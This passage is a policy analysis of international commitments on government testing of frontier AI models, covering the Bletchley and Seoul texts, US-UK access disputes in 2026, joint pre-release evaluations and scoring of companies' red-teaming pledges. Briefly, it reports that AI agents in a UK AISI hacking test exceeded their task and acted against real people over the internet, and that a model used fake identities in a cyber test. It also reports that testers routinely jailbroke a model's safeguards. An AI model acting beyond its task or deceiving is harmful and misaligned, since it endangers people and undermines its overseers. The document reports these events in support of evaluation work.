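At Bletchley, governments accepted a role in outside evaluations of frontier models "developed within their countries". They added, in the text that the UK government published, that this was "without prejudice to the responsibilities and competences" of governments elsewhere to protect their citizens from models in use there. In law, "without prejudice" means that a clause leaves existing rights as they were. A country where people use the model keeps any power it already had, such as the power to ban an unsafe product, but gains no right to test the model before launch.

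It was meant to get information instead. The governments planned to share test results with "other countries where the frontier AI model will be deployed", if they could do so safely. The future tense suggests that results should arrive before the launch. A country did not have to attend the Bletchley session to receive them. Sharing could save twenty governments from each running the same test, but it only works if the government doing the testing tests well, looks for the dangers the others care about, and passes on what it finds.

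Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, a company has one home government, that of the country where it is headquartered. In AGORA's copy of the text, the companies also said their thresholds should align with international agreements "to which their home governments are party". This wording does not cover a treaty that only their users' countries have joined.

The Seoul commitments give no role to the countries where people use a model, so the British government has no standing merely because millions of British people use OpenAI's products. Another government's testers can qualify under the phrase "other bodies their governments deem appropriate", which most naturally means bodies that the company's home government approves. The home government has no veto, though, because the companies introduced the list of evaluators with "such as". OpenAI could therefore consider British results without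 American approval, or treat UK AISI as an independent evaluator.

| Case | Bletchley testing statement | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| American model used in Britain | The US sees that outside tests happen. Britain keeps its own powers and may receive results | The US is the home government. Britain has no role as a country of users |
| Company with research staff in several countries | Possibly several governments | Only the government where the company has its headquarters |
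| Zhipu.ai | China took no part | China is the home government |
| G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute | The United Arab Emirates took no part | The United Arab Emirates is the home government |
| Country with many users and no developer | It keeps its own powers and may receive results | No role, unless a home government approves its testers |

Google DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory, is an example of the second case. It took part at Bletchley under its own name, and Britain could reasonably argue that a model designed in London was developed in Britain. At Seoul only Google joined, and its headquarters are in California, so the home government is American. The Bletchley principle puts testers closer to the people who know the model, but development can be spread across researchers in London, a data centre in a third country and a safety team in a fourth. The Seoul rule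 avoids disputes over where a model was developed by using the location of the company's headquarters, which may have little to do with where the work or the harm occurs.

In June 2026 the US government used nationality as a third basis for control. It directed Anthropic to deny its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company suspended access for all customers because it could not easily comply otherwise. A home government can therefore interfere with a company's own research staff as well as foreign testers.

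The Seoul rule produces odd results for signatories outside the West. Zhipu.ai's home government is China's, which took part in neither the Bletchley testing session nor the Seoul ministerial statement. Zhipu could keep its promise by sharing unpublished information with Beijing alone, and China has made no plan under these texts to pass on test results. The Emirati case is slightly better because the country's ministers joined the Seoul statement, reproduced by the Australian Government, and so recognised a role in promoting outside evaluations of models "developed in our jurisdictions". They planned to share evaluation datasets, but not results. However, the Abu Dhabi government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, so if the institute's home government tested its models, the state would be checking its own laboratory.

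American oversight does little to fill this gap. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the administration's review framework relies on voluntary cooperation from developers, which makes it unsuited to laboratories in adversarial nations. The framework also does not cover open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said it was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Anyone can download models like these and test them without Beijing's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

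A country with many users and no developer is worst off. Under the Bletchley principle it can hope to receive results, and the participants said they would "look to support" testing capabilities in developing countries. Under the Seoul rule it has no company of its own. It could use its existing powers to block a model, but it would have little evidence for doing so, and its citizens would lose a product they want.

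### How much did governments share across borders?

The United States and Britain have cooperated most closely. Their institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described voluntary work with both institutes to strengthen their models' safeguards. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that when Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its first Mythos model was too dangerous to release, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States that got access to judge the model's safety. The institute published its evaluation within a week. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, called its partnership with the US government "very robust" and attributed this to Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network.

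This went further than the governments had planned at Bletchley, which was for one government to test a model and send its results abroad. Here a company gave the model itself to a second government, so Britain could investigate its own concerns instead of relying on American tests. But such access depends on the company's consent and, as became clear in 2026, on the US government's.

The European Union got less access, although it also took part in the Bletchley summit. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not test.

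For other governments, the main channel has been the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Leaders at the Seoul summit expressed a "shared ambition" to create such a network, and it began in 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to CEPA, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes.

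The network's members divide the work in joint exercises. Kenya's work on tasks and translation for the 2025 exercise was valuable because a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Swahili, which an American tester might never try. The Seoul ministers had asked for methods that took account of "cultural and linguistic diversity". But since Kenya apparently didn't run a model itself, it gained little ability to check the next one alone. Taking part also didn't give Kenya any claim to an unreleased model.

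In July 2026, Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, urged Washington to revive safety reviews through the network, "including for leading-edge models" (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*). American policy was already moving in the opposite direction.

### The dispute of September and October 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his executive order on AI, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. The administration lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, and in August it completed a "voluntary framework" for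 reviewing frontier models but kept the text secret.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first letting UK AISI test it. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received access. Anthropic did not explain the decision. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the institute had documented Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cyber test in July, but nobody has shown that this influenced the decision. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said that UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders".

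Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a senior official explained the request by saying that the companies are American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

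According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the models at issue were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. British testers could presumably use the public versions, but they had lost the chance to find a problem before launch and any deeper access the companies might have offered.

It is unclear when the policy began. Some later accounts treat Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 as a response to the White House request, but that model came out more than three weeks before Politico's report. A standing policy, which the official claimed existed, would explain the order of events. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, which Stan quotes, Anthropic said the model was available only to American organisations and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to include international partners,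 which would also explain the order. The policy is compatible with the British test of GPT-6 Astra if American testers had seen that model first. Washington probably already influenced foreign access by early September, but the public evidence doesn't settle it.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to the summary in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), UK AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The report came from one newspaper, and Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The reversal also left the rules unclear. Two days later, *The Many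 Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still said outsiders could not tell whether the secret framework ruled out sharing models with foreign governments.

### Should the home government go first?

Washington's practical argument was about cybersecurity. Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. If a new model can find weaknesses in the software that runs a power grid, the country that learns this first can start repairs. Each organisation with access is also another place from which the model or its findings could leak.

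This is a decent argument for a short head start before release. It is a much weaker reason to keep a model from a trusted ally's testers once the public can use it, since any attacker can use it too. A head start also need not exclude anyone, because American and British testers could work at the same time and agree to keep their findings secret until both countries had repaired their systems.

The official's other reason was that the companies are American. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that Trump put this more strongly, saying that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argued more carefully that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that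 depends on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He was describing American thinking more than endorsing it, and he concluded that any British strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious".

UK AISI's role falls far short of governing, though, because it cannot stop a release and companies can ignore its findings. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it were not "the global leader in censorship". His complaint is about online speech law and has little bearing on whether the institute should test a model's hacking skills.

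The best argument on the British side is that UK AISI may be the more capable tester. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, a rule that puts the home government first can give the work to the weaker tester, which hurts American users as well as British ones. Letting UK AISI test second would reduce the harm, but testers often get only days before a launch, so it may not get to test the model before release at all.

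The United States also stands to lose influence. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported after the June controls that some foreign governments doubted they could depend on American models. Kerry counted 46 countries putting public money into some 135 "sovereign AI" projects, intended to give them their own technology. These projects long predate the September dispute, but a government that can neither test American models nor count on keeping them has more reason to pay for alternatives. If the alternatives succeed, the United States will be the home government of fewer frontier models.

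Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew a different lesson, arguing that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Britain could require a test before anyone sells a model in the country, using powers that the Bletchley statement left untouched. In August the government had not committed to replacing its voluntary system, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A testing law would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate, but the US government could still forbid them to hand over their models. They would then have to stay out of the British market or defy their home government.

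### What the dispute reveals about the Seoul wording

OpenAI and Anthropic could comply with the White House request without breaking their Seoul commitments. The commitments named the companies' home government as a source of test results and a trusted recipient of information, and let that government decide which other official testers were appropriate. In practice, the White House treated UK AISI as not yet appropriate in September and as appropriate in October. The British government had co-hosted the summit that produced the commitments, but it could not point to any sentence in them that either company had violated.

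None of the officials in these reports cited the Seoul text, so its wording probably did not cause the dispute. The text does not give a home government the right to test first. The companies agreed only to consider that government's results "as appropriate", and they set no order for government testing. But the commitments also contain nothing that a deploying country could use to object.

Britain had a somewhat better complaint under the Bletchley statement. The United States had agreed to work "in collaboration with other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which describes Britain well, and had planned to share its results with countries where the model would be deployed. It could have tested first and still followed that plan by sending Britain its findings before the launch. Neither Stan nor Kelly mentions an offer to do so. But the statement called for collaboration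 only "as appropriate", and a government that cites national security can nearly always argue that sharing would not be safe.

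## Did governments get to test models before release?

Governments tested some models before release. The British institute had tested an unreleased frontier model by early 2024, and the American one began later that year. But both needed the developer's consent, and several important models were released without a British test. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a test made any difference.

### What officials told Parliament after Bletchley

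Britain had asked for access well before the summit. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Each agreed to let British officials test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", a phrase his staff had negotiated without settling what it meant in practice.

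The government first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused to consider it, partly because other governments, democratic or not, could then ask for the same. Officials realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat window, so they dropped the request and privately admitted that making it had been a mistake. The two sides also compromised on secrecy. The companies would keep no logs of the government's tests, and the testers would not type classified information into the models. For example, a tester could ask for equally advanced help with a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

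Matt Clifford, who had been the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, told MPs on 8 November 2023, a week after the summit, that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on "pre-deployment testing" of their next models for the most extreme risks. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), is the fullest official account of what the British government thought the companies had agreed to.

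Clifford described the Bletchley testing statement as stronger than it was. In it, the companies recognised the importance of working with governments on testing but did not promise anyone access to their models. When an MP asked whether developers had agreed to give full access, Clifford said the statement showed them agreeing to access "consistent with pre-deployment testing for extreme risks". He may have had private assurances from the companies in mind. He was more accurate about whether the statement was binding, telling the committee that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

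He also said Britain wanted governments to be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. For a chatbot, access through a chat window would be enough. If customers could fine-tune the model, testers should be able to as well, and if anyone could download it, testers should get the full model. He did not ask for versions with reduced safeguards.

Even this access was not yet settled. The UK was still negotiating what Clifford called "very complex documents" with the three companies from the Downing Street meeting, and he mentioned no such talks with the other six. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and Clifford thought growing commercial pressure would make a similar wait much harder with its next model.

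### The access reports of spring 2024

In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with UK AISI before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* summarised the report and the companies' replies. Anthropic had just launched Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it first. The newsletter called Claude 3 the most powerful model then available to the public.

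Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. Unnamed people at the companies worried that tests could leak trade secrets or slow launches.

Anthropic soon overcame the difficulty. UK AISI tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, as Clark later said in a post quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Meta's answer had some support in the Bletchley text, which gives the main role in outside testing to the country where a developer builds the model. But the US government, to which Meta was deferring, had no announced arrangement for testing Meta's models. The US institute did not announce its first access agreements until August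 2024, and Meta was not a party to them.

It is harder to say whether the companies broke a promise. Readers of the newsletter pointed out that nobody had published a written pledge to give the UK early access, and one suspected that the supposed commitment was only the vague statement from Bletchley. Another thought there had probably been a verbal agreement, since the companies did not deny one when reporters asked. Clifford's evidence makes a verbal agreement more likely. If so, the companies let down a government that had relied on their word, but they didn't breach any published text.

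UK AISI's own account was more positive. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, in May 2024, its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies". But he mentioned only one frontier model that the institute had tested before release. This was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later identified, citing three unnamed sources. That would fit Politico's report that only Google DeepMind had cooperated.

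Ilott and Leung report in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. TIME counted at least three that the institute had tested before launch, so most of the 16 may already have been public when they were tested. Testing a public model is still useful, but it can't show that the companies kept the agreement Clifford described.

### The US agreements of August 2024

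On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would also work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

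These agreements were more specific than anything in the four voluntary texts because they named the tester, the companies and the stage of testing. NIST presented the work as building on the White House commitments, in which the companies had not offered to let any government test their models. In its announcement, NIST did not define a "major" model, say how long a test would last, or explain what would happen if a company released a model without offering it for testing.

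### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American and British institutes jointly tested two models before the end of 2024, first an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. For each model, the institutes ran separate tests and compared their results. They gave the developer their initial findings before release and published a technical report afterwards.

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task, such as finding a hidden piece of text on a badly protected computer. The model proposed a command, the software ran it and returned the result, and the cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. In the main hacking tests, a model passed a task if at least one of ten attempts worked, which measures what a persistent user could achieve. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each independent attempt would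 pass about 65% of the time.

The table gives the main results, with the best score by an older model in brackets.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Government report | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Domains | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, hacking, software and AI development |
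| Length of access | "Limited period" | "Limited period" |
| US hacking test, 40 tasks | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK hacking test, apprentice level | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) in the technical report, 36% (46%) in the summary |
| US test of improving AI models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK software engineering test | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK general reasoning test | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Some of these gaps amount to one task. In the report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) used 14 apprentice-level hacking tasks, so the new model's lead of 36% to 29% comes from solving five tasks instead of four. It trailed by one task on the American hacking test. On that evidence, the upgrade had not made Claude's hacking much more dangerous.

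The American biology test consisted of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude did much worse than human experts on most of them, but it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software. UK AISI kept its biology findings for both models private, so the public saw only the American evidence on one of the most serious risks.

The clearest weakness the testers found was in Claude's safeguards. The US institute got past them in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks. The British testers, who also used private methods, could "routinely" do the same, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. NIST noted that other models had similar weaknesses. The two institutes did not publish a safeguards test for o1.

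The o1 exercise shows how much a test can depend on the version a company supplies. US AISI and UK AISI received a version without the full set of protections planned for public release. This version also had trouble using software tools, so the testers had to adapt their programs to help it recover from errors. They warned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

Staff from the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency helped assess o1's hacking skills, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. A private tester could not easily have assembled that group. The model solved three cryptography challenges that no older model had managed.

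The results of the two exercises may not be directly comparable. In the first report, the upgraded Claude scored 57% on the American test of improving AI models. In the second, the best older model scored only 49% on the same kind of test, even though NIST listed the upgraded Claude among the older models used for comparison. Either the method changed or the scores vary a lot between runs. The conflicting figures for o1's apprentice-level hacking score look like a simple mistake in one of the documents.

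The institutes called their findings preliminary and expected real users to discover techniques they had missed. They had also spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, so a determined user might get more out of the models. Above all, they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that either model was "safe or appropriate for release".

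### Did Google break its Seoul pledge over Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models "by meaningful margins". It published a short safety document 22 days later. On 28 April it added a 17-page version, in which it mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, published the letter.

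Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It told TIME that its models went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", as part of its development process. But it said it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release. The other outside testers included Apollo Research and two security firms, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

The Seoul text only modestly supports the complaint about late reporting. The companies promised to be open about how they were carrying out their commitments but set no deadline, so Google could say that it had eventually published what it had promised. The White House commitments support the complaint better, because in them the companies promised reports on major public releases that went beyond the existing state of the art. Fortune (2025) judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly one of these. That pledge has no deadline either,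 but a report on whether a model is fit to deploy is much less useful a month after deployment.

Google defended the delay by saying that the March release was "experimental" and that a full safety document would follow at the proper launch. Yet within days it had offered the model to all of its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions. The Seoul companies never defined "deployment", which left room for Google's argument, but it is a poor one. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, which is what most people would take the word to mean.

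The critics' strongest complaint was that Google would not say whether any government had tested the model. In paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, the companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," they involve outsiders such as governments in assessing the risks of their models. Google's phrase "third-party external testers" explains very little, and the company had failed to answer an earlier press question about government testing. Google could argue that the paragraph requires only a general account of its practices, not a list of testers for each model. But its documents did not show whether UK AISI had been involved at all.

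Releasing the model before UK AISI had seen it did not break the Seoul commitments, which did not include a promise to arrange government tests. It does conflict with Clifford's 2023 statement to MPs that the companies, including Google, would work with governments on testing before releasing their next models.

Google's public reply also gave the wrong impression. Most readers would assume that checks made during the "development process" come before release, but the British check came afterwards. The statement is literally true only if development continued after release.

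PauseAI said it singled out Google because DeepMind is based in London, and that other companies had committed similar apparent violations. The letter's signatories asked for a remedy that would help in all these cases. For each release, the company would name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested the model, and give the exact dates of the testing.

### More access and less publicity in 2026

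On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the successor to the US institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. This gave CAISI agreements with five leading American developers, up from two in 2024. Meta was not among the companies named.

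NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes terms that go well beyond what Clifford asked for in 2023. Companies "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Early British testers had to ask about harmless viruses because they could not type secrets into a company's system. In a classified setting, a weapons expert can ask the real question and compare the answer with secret information.

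CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on leading models that companies had not released. NIST did not list the models or say how many evaluations took place before release. The agreements also cover testing after release, so the total may include models that were already public. Outsiders have had even less information since June, when the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

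Britain also gained access. On the same day as the CAISI announcement, UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards. CEPA reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed to share frontier models with the institute before deployment. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's first Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April. In 2024, the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four weeks after the model's release.

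The institute later tested GPT-5.5 and, by September, GPT-6 Astra before their releases. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that month without giving it to the institute. The US-UK dispute that followed cut off early access for 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. This seems inconsistent with the reports about Claude 3 two years earlier. The Financial Times's broader claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch also conflicts with Google's own account of Gemini 2.5 Pro. By 2026, early access was normal enough that a refusal made headlines, but companies had released important models without it before.

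A safety problem also limited the institute's testing that autumn. During one of its hacking tests, AI agents went beyond their task and used their internet connection to take sustained action against real people. The institute reported this in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So for some of September, the institute could not have run its most demanding hacking tests on a new model even if a company had supplied one.

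### Did a government test ever change a release?

The best public example is GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the jailbreak that UK AISI found before the April 2026 release. If so, a government test made the product safer, although the institute could not verify the fix. There is no public sign that the finding delayed the launch.

Other evidence suggests that such fixes are fairly common. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the British government's annual report, write that UK AISI has found "dozens of vulnerabilities" by testing models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the institutes' help with their safeguards, and NIST says that CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements". Companies also have good reason to fix a flaw that a government has shown them. But none of these sources gives the number of flaws that companies fixed before launch, and NIST names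 no product that improved.

There is much less evidence that a test has ever stopped or delayed a model. Anthropic held back its first Mythos model, but it announced this six days before UK AISI published its findings. The institute might have warned the company privately, though there is no public account of this. The US government restricted later Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, apparently with little regard to CAISI's evaluations. In November Anthropic postponed another model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. The company was therefore setting its own standard for release.

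This pattern partly reflects what the tests can find. A jailbreak is a specific flaw that a company may be able to block in a few days. If testers find that a model is skilled at hacking, the company can't easily remove the skill, so it has to restrict access, add safeguards or accept the risk. The institutes have declined to make that choice for it. Ilott and Leung wrote that UK AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates", and the joint reports of 2024 offered no view on whether either company should release its model. Some tests will also find nothing new. Two of TIME's sources said this happened with Gemini Ultra, which would have left Google with nothing to change.

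To be confident that a test changed a release, an outsider would need to know what the testers found before launch, what the company did about it, and whether the testers then checked the released version. The public rarely gets all of this. When the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they gave Anthropic their initial findings before release and later reported that the model's safeguards were easy to get around, but they did not report whether Anthropic had changed anything in between. OpenAI's safety report on o1 mentioned the government tests but left out the results.

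TIME reported that UK AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often doesn't disclose its results or whether companies acted on them. The institute also has to stay on good terms with the companies. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, said this kind of relationship was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". The US government has become even more secretive. The White House kept its August 2026 testing framework secret and later declined to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

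The British government has already disclosed that its institute found dozens of vulnerabilities. It could also disclose how many of these the companies fixed before launch, and how many of those fixes the institute confirmed, without helping anyone attack a model.

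## Did companies carry out the outside testing they pledged?

Several of the leading companies carried out at least some of the outside testing they pledged. For most of the others, there is too little public evidence to tell. A government that tests a model may publish its own account, but when a company brings in private experts, the company's documents are often the only evidence that a test took place.

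### How the White House companies scored

The first comprehensive check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 companies that made the White House commitments, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The researchers presented it at AIES, a peer-reviewed conference on AI, ethics and society. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items taken from the original wording, and gave a company one point for each item its documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team discussed the rest, and blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

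On average, companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which joined a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. But these totals don't measure testing well. Companies earned four points for labelling AI-generated audio and images even if their models produced neither. This helped IBM reach 53% overall despite scoring zero for red-teaming.

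Three items dealt with red-teaming: whether a company's staff attacked its models, whether outsiders did, and whether the testing covered every danger on the White House list, from biological weapons to bias. The average score was 35%. Seven companies earned the point for internal red-teaming and eight for external red-teaming, but only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the third. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft missed it because each had not shown that it tested for self-replication, the effects of giving a model tools, or both. These gaps matter more now that companies run models as agents.

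The table shows what Wang and colleagues found on outside red-teaming. Scale AI and Stability AI also earned the point.

| Company | Point? | What the company had disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | A standing network of outside experts |
| Anthropic | Yes | Work with outside biosecurity experts, and a public red-teaming challenge |
| Google | Yes | Tests by a few independent groups, and the public challenge |
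| Meta | Yes | Tests with outside experts, and the public challenge |
| Cohere, Nvidia | Yes | The public challenge |
| IBM | No | Tests of its Granite models by another company, with no account of how they worked |
| Inflection | No | Outside experts commissioned, with no details |
| Salesforce | No | Two external exercises, with too little detail to judge them |
| Apple | No | Projects with internal and external participants, but no detailed programme |
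| Adobe | No | Outside security researchers and a bug bounty |
| Microsoft | No | Plans to build up outside testing, but no clear sign that outsiders had tested its models |
| Amazon | No | "No relevant evidence found" |
| Palantir | No | "No relevant evidence found" |

The scorers applied their criteria inconsistently. Cohere and Nvidia earned the point for taking part in one public event, while IBM, which had another company attack its models, did not. IBM's arrangement looks closer to the pledge, which describes a detailed regime "drawing on independent domain experts". The entry for Amazon also conflicts with another part of the study, where the scorers note that Amazon reported using external red-teaming but left out the results. They also gave Anthropic the point for covering every danger without mentioning tool use in their reasons, although Google lost the same point for leaving tool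 use out.

The total of eight companies out of 16 therefore depends heavily on the rule for awarding the point. If every company that reported some organised testing by outsiders had earned it, the total would have been 13, with the addition of Amazon, Apple, IBM, Inflection and Salesforce. If the public challenge had not counted, at most six companies would have earned the point.

The seven companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69% overall, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The groups were nearly even on outside red-teaming, with four companies in each earning the point. The later group did much worse on internal red-teaming, where Nvidia was the only one of the eight to score.

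### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so undisclosed tests earned no credit. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so Inflection could have kept its red-teaming promise in full and still scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it is fair to judge such prominent public pledges by what companies disclose.

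The scoring also excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. This gave each company control over its own score but left out some of the best evidence. If a testing group published its own report on a model and the developer said nothing about it, the developer would get no credit.

A point can also mislead, because a company that gave two experts a few days with a model and ignored their findings could earn the same point as one that delayed a launch over such findings. The scores can't show that the pledge caused any testing, since some companies were probably using outside testers before July 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did and whether they changed anything because of it.

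The clearest evidence of a shortfall is that most companies did not publish test results they had promised to release. Their reporting commitment covered the results of adversarial tests of a model's fitness for deployment, but only five of the 16 companies earned the point for publishing them: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Google described three types of external testing for its Gemini models but not what the testers found. Meta explained its methods but also left out the results.

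Companies whose flagship models trailed their rivals' have a partial defence. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, but the July 2023 text covers only models more powerful than any then on the market, so these companies could say they had not pledged to report on theirs. That is a reasonable reading of the text, but an odd position for companies that had promised the public more openness about safety.

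Companies' claims of success also need checking. Salesforce said it encouraged outsiders to report flaws through its bug bounty, but it had not said whether the bounty covered its AI systems. Eight of the 16 companies either offered a bounty for AI flaws or included AI in an existing scheme. The other eight scored zero on the commitment to encourage outside reporting.

An earlier review reached similar conclusions. A year after the first commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found more evidence of progress on red-teaming than on public reporting or rewards for outsiders who find flaws.

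### What companies told the OECD

The Hiroshima code has no signatories to score, but the form for the OECD's reporting scheme includes a question on whether organisations use "external independent expertise" to identify and assess risks, "and if yes, how?"

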